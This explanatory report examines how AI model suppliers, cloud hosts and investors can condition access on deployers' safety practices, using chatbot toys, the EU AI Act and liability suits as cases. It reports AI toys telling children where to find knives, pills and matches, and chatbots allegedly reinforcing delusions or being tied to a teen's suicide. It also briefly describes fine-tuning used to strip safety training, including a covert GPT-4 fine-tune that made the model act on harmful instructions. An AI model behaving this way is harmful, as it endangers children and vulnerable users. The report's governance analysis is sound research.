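# Conditioning AI model licences, cloud hosting and investment on deployers' safety practices

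## Who supplies AI deployers and what suppliers can demand

A deployer is a company that builds a product for the public on an artificial intelligence model, the trained program that produces the text or speech. It usually gets the model from a developer such as OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, rents computers in a cloud host's data centres to run it, and raises money from investors. The developer, cloud host and investors are the deployer's suppliers.

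Most of the conditions suppliers attach to what they provide concern price and ownership, but some concern safety: a supplier can turn away certain customers, forbid certain uses, or insist that a deployer test its product and report accidents. Such conditions are appealing partly because deployers are hard for a government to regulate directly. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, describe the companies that adapt other people's models as numerous, diverse and spread across the globe. The developers of the underlying models are generally well resourced and can take effective precautions. But a model developer is unlikely to foresee every risk its customers will create, and if governments press it too hard, it may forbid too much.

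### A talking toy and its suppliers

Curio, a toymaker, sells a stuffed rocket called Grok (unrelated to xAI's model) for $99 and markets it for children aged 3 to 12. NYPIRG's *Toyland Report 2025* (2025), a consumer group's survey of toy hazards, compares chatbot toys like this one with Hello Barbie, a talking doll that Mattel launched in 2015. The doll sent a recording of the child to the company's servers, which picked the best reply from thousands of lines scripted by writers. Mattel could check those lines before a child heard them, but Curio can't do the same because a chatbot composes a new answer each time. Curio also gets the model that composes the answers from another company.

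An investor typically buys a share of the company, sees whatever the company opens to it before the deal and whatever the contract grants it afterwards, and can withhold any sum it has not yet paid. Withholding money can affect even customers who already own the product, as another toy shows. Embodied, a robotics company, sold a $799 children's robot called Moxie. In December 2024, according to Axios' *Maker of AI robots for kids abruptly shutters* (2024), Embodied told customers that it was closing and that it expected every Moxie to stop working, probably within days. In its *Closing FAQs*, Embodied blamed a lead investor who had been ready to complete a funding round and pulled out at the last minute. Without that funding, Embodied could not keep running the cloud service that Moxie needed to work. Nothing in the announcement suggests that the investor had safety in mind, but an investor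 concerned about safety could also withhold its money before a funding round closes.

The cloud host sells computing time. According to *AI toys monitor children with technology from Microsoft, OpenAI and Epic Games*, by Nuremberg toy fair organiser Spielwarenmesse, Curio's toys send a child's words by Wi-Fi to Microsoft's Azure cloud, where an OpenAI language model runs, and then speak the answer in a child's voice. A host knows who holds the account and how much computing the customer uses. BlueDot Impact, a non-profit that runs courses on AI safety, explains one proposal under which hosts would keep a risk profile of each customer and tell the government about any that seems to draw far more computing power than its stated project needs. That test is suited to detecting the training of a large model, but it would not flag a company whose teddy bear tells children where to find matches.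 The host can withdraw its computing service, which is enough to disable a toy like Moxie.

Host and model supplier can also be the same company. In *Governing AI* (2023), Microsoft's vice chair, Brad Smith, describes how Microsoft runs OpenAI's models on Azure and sells access to them itself, with its own safety systems on top. A toymaker that buys this way answers to Microsoft first. Outsiders can't easily tell which way a given toymaker buys. Curio names two outside vendors, Kids Web Services and Azure Cognitive Services, in *Is My Child's AI Toy Safe From Hackers?*, a page for parents. NYPIRG had to read Curio's fine print to find OpenAI and Perplexity AI, on a list of "operators" who may receive a child's information.

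The model supplier provides the answers, so it can see the conversation. Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026) tells paying developers that the company logs prompts and responses for a limited time, to catch breaches of its rules and to meet legal demands. But the logs are text, and a question about dinosaurs does not reveal whether a seven-year-old asked it or what age range the toymaker printed on the box. The supplier can also withdraw access altogether, as OpenAI did in November 2025 to FoloToy, the maker of a talking bear called Kumma, according to OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI toys* (2025). Curio assures parents that its outside AI service keeps data only for the length of a single conversation, which is good for the child's privacy but leaves the supplier with no record to review when a complaint comes in.

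The toymaker is the deployer in this chain, and it sees the most. Curio turns a child's speech into a transcript, keeps the transcript for 90 days and lets parents read it in an app. It also decides what the toy will and will not discuss. When NYPIRG's testers asked where to find dangerous things around the house, Curio's toy, Grok, mostly refused or sent them to an adult. Kumma, a toy running OpenAI's GPT-4o, told them where to look for knives, pills and matches. Both toys' supply chains include OpenAI, and although the two toymakers may use different versions of its models, a good part of the difference probably comes from what each built around the model.

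Kumma's owners could also switch to other models through a web page. With a model from the French developer Mistral, the bear explained step by step how to light a match. If a supplier cuts off a toy like this, the toy's maker may simply switch to a competitor's model.

Parents, at the end of the supply chain, deal with the toymaker and often cannot find out who supplies its AI. Neither the packaging nor the product page for Miko 3, a small wheeled robot that NYPIRG also tested, listed the model it uses.

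### API access and open weights

A model supplier can monitor how a toymaker uses its model and cut off access only because the model stays on computers run by the supplier or its host. This arrangement is called API access, because the toymaker's software reaches the model through an application programming interface, which lets one program call another. The software sends a prompt over the internet, and the computers running the model send back the output. The supplier can record, filter or refuse any request, and can end the service by cancelling the toymaker's credentials.

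A developer gives all of that up when it releases an open-weight model. It publishes the model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model responds. Anyone can then download the file and run the model without sending requests to the developer, so the developer can't monitor use or cut off access. It can stop distributing the file, but it can't recall existing copies. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, a 2024 paper by the Stanford researcher Kevin Klyman, compared the policies of 30 developers, 12 of which had released the weights of their main models.

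Open release also makes it easier to undo the safeguards inside the model. Williams and colleagues write that if a developer trains its model to refuse to give advice on acquiring chemical weapons, a company further down the supply chain might be able to override that training, and that the risk from such changes may be greater once the weights are public.

The developer keeps the licence and the chance to sue anyone who breaks it. Klyman doubted how useful this was. Responsible AI licences permit any use of a model except for a list of forbidden purposes, but as of 2024 nobody had tested in law whether a developer could enforce those restrictions, and few people were employed to try. Klyman still expected such terms to do some good, reasoning that most companies are not bad actors and may follow a clear rule even where enforcement is patchy.

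Companies that use open-weight models may still depend on a supplier that can cut them off. A toymaker that runs such a model on rented computers has a cloud host, which can turn the machines off. Another company may download the model, run it and sell API access to it, and that company then holds the control that the developer gave away. The Technology Innovation Institute, a research centre in Abu Dhabi, forbade selling access in this way in its licence for the open-weight model Falcon 180B.

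### Identity, use and practice

A safety condition can concern who the customer is, what the customer does with the model, or how carefully the customer works. Model suppliers' rules for children's products include all three.

An identity condition concerns who the customer is. Google requires anyone who uses its Gemini models through the API to be at least 18 and to work from a region where it offers the service. Such conditions may have little to do with safety. Alibaba Cloud barred companies with more than 100 million users from using its Qwen-VL model, which looks more like a rule against rivals than a safety measure.

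A use restriction limits the purposes a model may be used for. Google also forbids developers to put the Gemini API into any product that is "directed towards or is likely to be accessed by" people under 18, so a chatbot toy is forbidden however well its maker designs it. Yet the journalist Frank Landymore reports in *Children's Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them* that testers from the US PIRG Education Fund found at least five toys online whose makers claim they run on Gemini. Either those claims are false or Google is not enforcing its rule.

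A practice requirement concerns how a deployer operates. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, permits products for minors but asks the companies that build them to adopt additional safeguards. These companies should verify ages, filter content, monitor for problems and teach children to use the product safely. They must also tell users that they are talking to an AI, and Anthropic says it will audit the companies periodically. Most of the safeguards are worded as "should", and a company risks suspension only if it ignores a request to adopt them or continues to have a high rate of violations. However, Anthropic's *Child safety guidance for developers* describes the same safeguards as ones the company "requires".

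OpenAI's position is harder to classify. It told NYPIRG that nobody under 13 may use its models, yet it lets toymakers build on them if they "keep minors safe". It offers toymakers tools for detecting harmful content, but NYPIRG could not establish whether toymakers have to use them. The condition that toymakers keep minors safe specifies a result but not a method, so it is closer to a use restriction than to a practice requirement.

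The distinction matters because a supplier has to check each kind differently. It can verify an identity from a document when the account opens. It can often infer a use from the traffic if the deployer has access through an API. Testing, age checks and incident handling happen inside the deployer's own business and leave little trace in the prompts, so a supplier that wants to check them needs reports from the deployer or a right to inspect.

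They are also the things a supplier is least able to do itself. Smith argues that AI's effects on particular groups of people often depend on the application, and that in many cases nobody can identify or test for them any earlier. Anthropic similarly leaves the choice of safeguards to its customers because, it says, they know best how their users will behave. But Williams and colleagues point out that a company that adapts a model may not have enough access to it, or enough information about it, to find the risks its changes have created. A supplier that demands testing may therefore have to help with it.

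Actual terms mix these kinds. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, barred customers from posting its models' output automatically, without a human step, where more than 100 people might see it. This is worded as a use restriction, but a deployer can comply only by changing how it operates. Published terms also may not be the ones that apply. Klyman notes that a company in a restricted industry, such as weapons, can negotiate its own contract without regulators or the public knowing. The question for each arrangement below, from model licences to card networks, is which of the three it covers.

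### Where the idea came from

Before the AI industry existed, providers of public computers, websites and social networks published acceptable use policies, which list what users may not do. AI developers adopted these policies and made them binding through terms of service or model licences. Responsible AI licences are an example of the licence approach. BigScience, an international research collaboration, and Meta both wrote use restrictions into custom licences for their models, so that the restrictions would accompany files that anyone could download.

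In 2022 three companies that sold access to language models, OpenAI, Cohere and AI21 Labs, jointly recommended that providers publish terms prohibiting material harm, such as spam, fraud and astroturfing (faking grassroots support). In November 2023, around the AI Safety Summit in Britain, seven large companies shared their policies on preventing and monitoring misuse. Developers' lists of prohibited uses varied widely. Stability AI itemised more than 45, while the Technology Innovation Institute named little beyond harming minors, spreading disinformation and harassing people. Stanford researchers who examined ten leading developers in 2023 found that all ten published their restrictions, but only three disclosed how they enforced them and only two gave users any justification when enforcing them.

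Smith's blueprint of May 2023 applied the idea to the computers that run AI models, borrowing from banking. Banks must verify their customers' identities, judge the risk each one poses and watch for suspicious transactions, a duty known as "know your customer", or KYC. Smith proposed a three-part version, KY3C. The developer of a powerful model would know the cloud on which it runs. For sensitive uses, the company that deals directly with the customer would know who that customer is. The public would know which content was AI-generated because it would be labelled.

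This was a broad proposal for legislation. Smith wanted government licences for the most capable models and for the data centres that run them, and wanted hosts to be able to step in as a second layer of protection where AI controls critical infrastructure. Such licensing might well have suited Microsoft, which already owned such data centres, though Smith thought model developers and infrastructure operators should be able to qualify with their own facilities. For companies that build applications, Smith relied mainly on existing law and an offer to help Microsoft's customers adopt good practice. The blueprint did not specify which company should collect and keep the customer's details when several companies stand between the model and its user.

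## When a condition changes what a deployer does

A toymaker that signs a contract promising to check ages and test its product still has to decide whether to do so. The work costs money every year, and the supplier may never notice if the toymaker skips it. A simple model of deterrence, with illustrative figures, helps show when the toymaker is likely to keep its promise.

### The deployer's calculation

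Let c be the yearly cost of the safety work, and p the chance that the supplier discovers a breach that year and acts on it. Let L be the deployer's loss if the supplier cuts it off: the cost of switching to another model plus the profit lost in the meantime. A deployer that cares only about money complies when

p × L > c

Suppose age checks and testing would cost a toymaker $200,000 a year, and its supplier has a 20% chance of catching a breach. If the supplier cut off access and no other model would do, the toymaker would spend $500,000 rebuilding its product and lose $1.5 million in profit while the toys didn't work. The loss, L, is then $2 million and the expected loss is $400,000, so complying is cheaper.

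A close substitute reduces the toymaker's loss. If connecting the toy to another company's model costs $100,000 and the toymaker loses $150,000 in profit during the changeover, L falls to $250,000 and the expected loss to $50,000, a quarter of the cost of the safety work. The supplier would then have to catch more than 80% of breaches to make compliance worthwhile again. If L fell below $200,000, compliance would not be worthwhile even if the supplier caught every breach.

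Wrongful cut-offs also weaken the threat. If a compliant toymaker still runs a risk q of losing access by mistake, complying only reduces its risk from p to q, so it gains from complying only if (p − q) × L > c. With L at $2 million and p at 20%, the toymaker loses money by complying if q is above 10%.

Identity conditions are effective in this model because an honest company can meet them cheaply. Practice requirements are ineffective because the required work costs money every year, so c is high, and the supplier sees little of that work, so p is low.

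An outright ban has a different weakness, which is that the penalty for disobeying can be the same as the result of obeying. A toymaker that obeys Google's rule against children's products has to stop using Gemini, and if it disobeys, Google makes it stop. Leaving voluntarily costs about as much as being thrown out, so c is roughly equal to L, and p × L can't exceed c unless detection is certain. If the five toys that testers found do run on Gemini, their makers may have had nothing to lose by waiting to be caught. Deterring them would take a further penalty, such as damages.

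The model leaves out a deployer's other reasons to be careful, including lawsuits, bad publicity and conscience. These lower the net cost of the safety work, and for many companies they probably matter more than the supplier does.

### The supplier's calculation

The supplier largely determines p by how much it spends on monitoring and how willing it is to lose a customer. It has a financial reason to enforce a condition when the monitoring costs and lost revenue are smaller than the liability and reputational harm it avoids.

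Suppose the toymaker's untested product has a 1% chance each year of causing a scandal that costs the supplier $20 million. Enforcement then avoids an expected loss of $200,000 a year. If monitoring costs $50,000 and the toymaker brings in $30,000 a year, the supplier should enforce. If the toymaker brings in $400,000, enforcement costs more than it saves. A supplier that reasons this way will be strict with small customers and lenient with large ones, unless the expected harm grows as fast as the revenue.

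Laws that hold suppliers liable for their customers' conduct give suppliers more reason to enforce their conditions, but a badly drafted law can discourage enforcement. *A History of Online Gatekeeping* (Zittrain, 2006) describes two American defamation cases about early online services. In 1991 a court found CompuServe not liable because it considered the company a passive conduit that could not screen what users uploaded. In 1995 another court held Prodigy to the stricter standard for publishers because Prodigy sold itself as a family service and removed objectionable posts. That court acknowledged that Prodigy might now prefer to become more passive. Congress overrode the Prodigy decision the following year, but a model supplier facing a similar rule would have a good reason not to read its logs.

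A condition can also save the supplier money without improving safety. When a toymaker switches to a competing supplier, its old supplier avoids the liability, but children still talk to the same untested toy.

### Kraakman's conditions for a gatekeeper

Lawyers and accountants faced a similar problem long before AI companies did. A fraudulent company often needs their signatures, so they can stop a fraud by refusing to help. In *Gatekeepers*, Kraakman (1986) asked when the law should penalise such people for not refusing.

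Zittrain sets out four requirements for using legal rules to make gatekeepers prevent misconduct. First, the misconduct must be serious, and practicable penalties on the wrongdoers must not be enough to deter it. Second, the gatekeepers must lack enough reason of their own to step in. Third, they must be able and willing to prevent the misconduct reliably, whatever the wrongdoers want and whoever else the wrongdoers could turn to. Fourth, legal rules must be able to induce gatekeepers to detect the misconduct at reasonable cost. Kraakman also considered the burden on innocent third parties, since a gatekeeper under pressure becomes harder for everyone to deal with.

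AI suppliers meet some of these conditions. Direct penalties are hard to apply because deployers are numerous and scattered, and a supplier may have little incentive of its own to police a profitable customer. Suppliers can also detect misconduct at reasonable cost when it shows up in API traffic. The problem is that a toymaker refused by a supplier can download a model instead, whereas a company that needs an audit has no such substitute for an accountant.

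Kraakman also distinguished the roles a gatekeeper can play. A bouncer turns people away on simple grounds, a chaperone watches and influences a client over a long relationship, and a whistleblower alerts the authorities. A bouncer is enough for an identity condition, but a practice requirement needs a chaperone. Accountants can act as chaperones because they come to know the client's business, whereas a model supplier with thousands of API customers knows very few of them that well.

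Regulators have nonetheless given large companies such duties in other industries. Van Loo's *The New Gatekeepers* describes firms that must reserve a contractual right to inspect the businesses they deal with, and must pressure or punish those that break the rules. This helps regulators who lack resources, but Van Loo warns that a poor design creates a large area of unaccountable private authority.

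### Weak rules on the deployer alone

A supplier also decides how safe to make its own model, and it may do less if the deployer has to make up the difference. *Fine-Tuning Games* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2023) provides the basic framework for studying this. A "generalist" builds a general-purpose model and a "specialist" adapts it for one market. They bargain over how to share the revenue, the generalist invests in the model, and the specialist then improves it, sells it unchanged or walks away. Because the specialist can walk away, the generalist has to share revenue with it, even when one of them faces much higher costs than the other.

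Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, added a regulator, which moves first and sets a minimum level of safety for either player or both. In the simplest version, revenue is proportional to the safety of the finished product, and each player's cost is the square of the safety it adds. If the generalist brings safety to b₀, the specialist raises it to b₁, and the generalist's share of revenue is s, their profits are:

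- generalist: s × b₁ − b₀²
- specialist: (1 − s) × b₁ − (b₁ − b₀)²

Suppose the generalist and the specialist split revenue evenly. Without regulation, each adds 0.25 to the product's safety, which reaches 0.5, and each earns 0.1875. Now suppose the regulator requires the specialist to deliver safety of at least 0.4, which the product already exceeds. The generalist can now invest nothing and leave the specialist to supply the whole 0.4, which cuts safety by a fifth. Revenue falls too, but the generalist earns more than before because its half is 0.2 and it has no costs. The specialist still earns 0.04, so it stays in business.

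The effect is smaller in the paper's own example, where the players renegotiate the split after the regulator sets a floor of 0.49, and safety falls from 0.50 to 0.49. Laufer and colleagues proved that for any fixed split that gives both players a share of the revenue, some weak floor on the specialist backfires. A floor at or above the unregulated level of safety can't backfire.

Floors on both players work much better. If the regulator requires 0.5 from the generalist and 1 from the specialist, safety doubles and, with an even split, each player's profit rises by a third, to 0.25. The players could not have achieved this through a promise alone, because once the generalist has contributed its share, the specialist gains by contributing less than it promised. In simulations of 49,686 games in which the players also invested in performance, weak floors aimed mainly at the specialist again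 lowered safety, while roughly balanced floors could leave both players better off.

The assumptions limit how far these results apply to AI products. In the game, the regulator punishes every breach and customers pay for safety, whereas parents often can't find out which model a toy uses, let alone how safe it is. A developer whose model serves thousands of different products is also unlikely to weaken it in response to a new rule for toymakers. The result is more worrying for a model sold mainly to one regulated industry, or for safety work that benefits only that industry, such as training a model to talk to young children.

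Williams and colleagues reach a compatible conclusion without a formal model. They expect governments will have to make upstream developers reduce the risks from later modifications, and they would also place targeted duties on downstream companies that can still raise risk to an unacceptable level.

A supplier could also set the specialist's floor by contract. With an even split and perfect enforcement, the supplier's most profitable demand under the formulas is 1.125, more than twice the unregulated level of safety. The supplier would provide a third of that safety itself, and the deployer would just break even. So a supplier can profit from a strict practice requirement, at least where customers pay for safety. In this game, a deployer that refuses earns nothing because no one else sells a model, but a deployer with a profitable alternative would reject those terms.

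### How close the substitutes are

The alternative may be an open-weight model or another company's closed model, which is available only through an API. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) estimated the quality of open-weight models using an index that puts models from different years on a common scale. For each one, Raschka looked for the date when a publicly available closed model first matched its score.

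On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, against 368 for the closed leader, Claude Fable 5.2. A closed model had reached Kimi's level 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. A deployer that lost access to every closed model that day could have switched to Kimi, which was roughly as capable as the best model available at the start of September. If its product had worked well in August, the product would probably have lost little quality.

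The gap between open and closed models hardly matters for a talking toy. Kumma, a teddy bear, ran on GPT-4o. According to the research firm SemiAnalysis, the open model DeepSeek V3 had matched GPT-4o by December 2024, with a composite benchmark score of 94.1 against 95.5. OpenAI cut off the bear's maker eleven months later. An open replacement may even be cheaper. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the best open model three points behind the closed leader at 60% of the price.

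Harder tasks leave a deployer more exposed. The research group Epoch AI estimates that open models have lagged by an average of four months on its general index since January 2026, but Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a longer lag. Public test scores may also overstate how capable open models are. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on tests with private questions.

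The newsletter Interconnects argues that closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible, while open models save a lot of money on tasks they can already do. A company selling an agent that hunts for software flaws could lose customers quickly if it fell half a year behind its competitors. Its L is large, so a supplier's threat should influence it. A toymaker's L is mostly the cost of engineering, retesting and finding a host. Suppliers therefore have the most influence over companies that need the newest models, and much less over makers of cheap consumer products, including some that children use.

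A cloud host could still impose conditions on a deployer that switches to an open-weight model. Ansari (*Beyond Training*, 2026) reviewed twenty ways of governing models while they run and found commercial technology in use for fifteen. But these methods are dependable only when the deployer cooperates. Fine-tuning (further training) can remove controls built into the model, though controls on the host's platform can survive. Deployers can also run small models on consumer hardware, without a cloud host.

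The US Supreme Court ruled against the file-sharing company Grokster in 2005, but Zittrain judged that the decision had no practical effect on the use of file-sharing software, because newer versions often had no central service to shut down.

### If suppliers agreed common terms

Suppliers could respond by agreeing on the same conditions, so that no deployer could shop around for easier ones. This looks feasible for closed models, since Interconnects counts only four substantive providers. OpenAI, Cohere and AI21 Labs made voluntary joint recommendations in 2022. Each supplier would also risk less revenue by setting strict terms if its competitors' terms were no looser.

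But common terms do little to increase the deployer's loss from a cut-off. The toymaker in the example could sign the same contract with the next supplier and break it again. Each cut-off would still cost $250,000, so the expected loss would stay at $50,000 a year. To raise it, suppliers would have to refuse customers that other suppliers had cut off, using something like the shared blacklist that card networks keep. Even then, the toymaker could move to an open-weight model. If that cost $400,000, the expected loss would be $80,000, well below the $200,000 cost of the safety work.

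A joint refusal to deal also carries a serious competition-law risk. The US Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a worthy purpose is a weak defence. In *Fashion Originators' Guild of America v. FTC* (1941), clothing makers jointly refused to supply shops that sold copies of their designs. The Supreme Court held the boycott unlawful and said it would have been unlawful even if the copying was itself illegal. In 1978 the Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe work. European Union law is somewhat more accommodating. It can exempt an agreement that brings benefits, gives consumers a fair share of them and restricts competition no more than necessary.

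The risk is much lower if an independent body publishes a standard and each supplier decides alone whether to adopt it and whom to serve. Separate decisions also limit the damage from mistakes, since one wrong entry on a shared blacklist could shut an innocent deployer out of every closed model. But they leave the rejected toymaker free to try the next supplier. A legislature could require the same conditions of all suppliers without any agreement between competitors, and could extend them to hosts of open-weight models, which a pact among closed developers would not cover.

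## Laws that make suppliers answer for deployers

No law yet gives AI suppliers a full list of conditions to impose on their customers. The European Union's AI Act comes closest because it places duties on each company in the supply chain. In the United States, the pressure on suppliers comes mainly from lawsuits filed after a deployer's product harms someone.

### Duties under the EU AI Act

Under the EU AI Act, a "deployer" is a business that uses an AI system in its work, while a company that builds a product on someone else's model is usually a "provider". *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) gives the example of a software firm that builds a general-purpose model into a tool for screening job applicants. The firm is the tool's provider, and an employer that uses it is a deployer. Because hiring is a high-risk use, the provider must manage the tool's risks, document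 how it works, make human oversight possible and complete a formal assessment of whether the tool meets the Act's requirements.

Article 25 extends these duties to companies that did not build the original system. A company becomes the provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system already on the market, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. For example, a recruiter that turns a general chatbot into a tool for ranking candidates becomes the provider of that tool. The chatbot's original provider is no longer responsible for the recruiter's version, but it must cooperate with the recruiter, supply the necessary information and give reasonable technical access.

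The original provider can avoid that duty to help, and does not have to hand over the documentation, if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. A use restriction in its terms is enough, and Article 25 does not require the provider to check whether customers comply. A recruiter that ignores the restriction takes on all of a provider's duties with little of the information it needs to fulfil them.

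Article 53 limits how far a model's developer can withdraw in this way. It requires developers of general-purpose models to give companies that build on their models enough information about the models' abilities and limits to meet their own duties. This information must include any acceptable use policy, though the Act largely leaves the content of that policy to the developer. Free and open-source models are exempt from this duty unless they pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

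Developers of models with systemic risk have further duties under Article 55. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The developer must test the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft and attack. Some systemic risks depend on what customers do, so Article 55 gives these developers a reason to check and restrict their customers. A voluntary code of practice explains how to comply, and *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) finds that the code demands extensive measures to prevent misuse. But systemic risks are large-scale ones, such as help with building weapons, and don't include much smaller dangers, such as a teddy bear that tells a child where to find matches.

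The duties have different start dates. Articles 53 and 55 have applied to new models since August 2, 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine developers since August 2, 2026. Article 25 is one of the rules for high-risk systems, which the EU postponed in its 2026 Digital Omnibus. These rules now start on December 2, 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring tools, and on August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as machinery. Until those dates, a model developer has to inform companies whose own high-risk duties have not yet begun.

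### Three options for modified models

A company that fine-tunes a model can also become the provider of a new model under the Act. Teichmann describes the threshold for this as a grey area, although in July 2025 the Commission suggested that the modification must use more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Few companies will reach that threshold, since fine-tuning typically costs less than 1% as much as the original training, according to research cited by Williams and colleagues. They also report that EU officials expect the rules to cover very few companies that fine-tune models.

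They consider three ways to fill the gap. One is for a government to regulate the modifying companies directly. It could then act against the business that created the risk, and well-meaning companies would know what to do. Even if companies only had to register, a regulator would know who they are. Their number makes direct regulation difficult. Microsoft's service for building on OpenAI's models grew from about 1,000 customer organisations to more than 18,000 during 2023. Compliance would cost start-ups the most, and some companies would ignore the rules because they expected nobody to catch them.

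A government could instead make the original developer limit the risk from modifications. The developer might check customers' identities, monitor their fine-tuning, forbid certain changes and leave a safety margin in its own tests. Many developers say they already do some of this, so a law would mostly bring the others up to the same standard. But the regulator could not act directly against a company that removed a model's safeguards. A developer might also set up a subsidiary to do the fine-tuning that the law bars the developer from doing. Extensive monitoring threatens customers' privacy, and many of the measures are impractical for open-weight models. They can also fail for closed models. In one experiment, researchers covertly fine-tuned GPT-4 through OpenAI's API so that it would act on harmful instructions.

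The third option is to issue voluntary guidance or clarify how negligence law applies, without writing new rules. This costs little, and lawsuits penalise only harm that has happened. But victims often can't find out what a developer did, and courts develop new doctrine slowly.

Williams and colleagues recommend regulating the original developers, issuing guidance now, and imposing direct duties on companies that modify models only once there is evidence that modified models are causing enough harm to justify them. These duties would cover only a company that modifies an already regulated model and either knowingly weakens its safeguards significantly or has other reason to think the risk has become unacceptable. The company would have to register and show either that the risk is acceptable or that it has reduced the risk.

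This order makes sense for dangerous modifications, but it does little about careless products. The analysis leaves out companies that use a model as it is, such as a toymaker that puts one into a toy bear without testing what the bear tells children. The measures it lists for developers are mostly identity checks and limits on modification, and don't include making customers verify ages or handle complaints.

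### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

The American case that examined a supplier's liability in the most depth involved Google and Character Technologies, whose app lets people chat with invented characters. Its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, had worked at Google on LaMDA, a conversational language model. According to the complaint, they wanted to release LaMDA to the public in 2021, but Google refused, citing its safety and fairness policies. Google employees had warned that users might read too much meaning into a chatbot's words. The two men left that November and started the company.

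In May 2023 Google's cloud business began supplying the computing power for Character Technologies' model in exchange for a convertible note, a loan that can turn into shares. In August 2024 Google agreed a $2.7 billion deal for a licence to use the model, and rehired both of the company's founders. Google was therefore the company's host and investor, and had previously employed its founders. It was the licensee, not the licensor, though the complaint alleged that the model had begun as Google's own work.

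Sewell Setzer, aged 14, started using Character.AI in April 2023. His parents saw him become withdrawn, and he died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, its founders and Google that October, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026).

Google asked the court to dismiss the claims against it, arguing that it had neither made nor distributed the app, and that investing in a company and selling it services did not amount to helping it do wrong. In May 2025 the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida allowed almost all the claims to go ahead (*Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, 2025). At that stage, a judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true and decides only whether they would support a legal claim.

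One theory treated Google as a component maker. Under Florida law, a component maker is liable if its part was defective and caused the harm, or if it substantially participated in building the part into a product that became defective as a result. The court held that it was enough for Garcia to allege that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology, and that the app could not have existed without Google's chips. It would not have been enough that Character Technologies had used technology similar to what Google had published.

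Garcia also accused Google of aiding and abetting. That claim requires substantial assistance and actual knowledge of the wrongdoing, so a supplier that carelessly failed to notice the wrongdoing is not liable. The court inferred knowledge from Google's internal research into the dangers of LaMDA. It noted that routine services open to everyone do not count as substantial assistance, which is why the Supreme Court had rejected a claim against Twitter over terrorists' use of its platform. Garcia alleged that Google's services were different because Google sold them only to sophisticated customers and tailored them to Character Technologies' needs.

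The claims of negligence, failure to warn, deceptive practices and unjust enrichment survived as well. The court dismissed only the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress. It declined to hold at that stage that a chatbot's output is speech protected by the First Amendment. It also accepted that the app was a product where Garcia's claims concerned its design rather than the ideas it expressed. She complained, among other things, that the app did not confirm users' ages and had no way to report problems. A supplier could demand safeguards of this kind through a practice requirement.

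Google told Law360 that it had not created, designed or managed the app "or any component part of it" (*Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*). The finding on knowledge was also open to challenge. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on Eric Goldman's blog, points out that the court could not yet consider what either company had done about the risks after 2021. If the companies had dealt with those risks, Google might have believed the app was safe.

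No court weighed that evidence. A filing of January 7, 2026 showed that Garcia had settled with Character Technologies, its founders and Google. CNN's Duffy reports that the defendants also settled four other cases, in New York, Colorado and Texas, and that the terms were not immediately available. The court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or ask to reopen it. The May 2025 order doesn't bind other courts, but it shows that a close relationship with a deployer can be enough to keep a supplier in a lawsuit.

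### Suits against an investor and a licensor

Plaintiffs have since tried similar claims against other suppliers. In December 2025 the estate of Suzanne Adams, a Connecticut woman whose son killed her and then himself, sued OpenAI and its largest investor, Microsoft. According to Fortune (2025), the estate alleges that ChatGPT reinforced the son's delusions about his mother, and that Microsoft approved the release of the model behind it despite knowing that OpenAI had cut safety testing short. The estate also sued 20 unnamed OpenAI employees and investors. Insurance Journal (2025) notes that OpenAI thanked Microsoft's teams "for their partnership on safe deployment" in its safety document for the model, a record that would not exist if Microsoft had stayed out of safety work.

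The lawsuit that comes closest to targeting an ordinary model supplier is against xAI, which develops the Grok models. Three Tennessee teenagers sued it in March 2026 over sexual images that a man had made from their photographs. According to NPR Illinois' *Tennessee teens sue Elon Musk's xAI over AI-generated child sexual abuse material* (2026), the man did not use xAI's chatbot, but the complaint alleges that he used another company's app, which ran on xAI's model. The plaintiffs accuse xAI of licensing its technology to such apps so that it could "outsource the liability". The law firm Lieff Cabraser says the complaint also alleges that xAI's own servers produced the images the apps requested. If so, xAI could have screened the requests.

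### The AI LEAD Act

The *AI LEAD Act*, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in the US Senate on September 29, 2025, would make it harder for suppliers to shift liability by contract. The bill would let victims sue an AI developer in federal court for careless design, inadequate warnings, broken promises about the product, or a defect that made the product unreasonably dangerous. The developer would be liable for such a defect even if it had taken all possible care.

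The bill would prohibit developers from including terms in contracts with deployers that waive rights or "unreasonably" limit liability for harm, and would make such terms unenforceable. Its effect would depend on what counts as "unreasonably" limiting liability. The bill does not mention indemnities, in which the deployer promises to repay whatever the developer has to pay a victim. A developer could argue that an indemnity does not limit liability, because the victim would still be paid.

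Suppliers would still benefit from use restrictions. A deployer would be liable as if it were the developer if it substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it in a way that caused the harm. A use that the developer intended could not count as misuse, which would give the developer a reason to define the intended use narrowly. If the developer defined none, a court would infer one from the market it targeted and how it distributed the system. But a developer could not rely on a prohibition it expected customers to ignore, because it would also be liable for dangerous defects when people misused the system in reasonably foreseeable ways.

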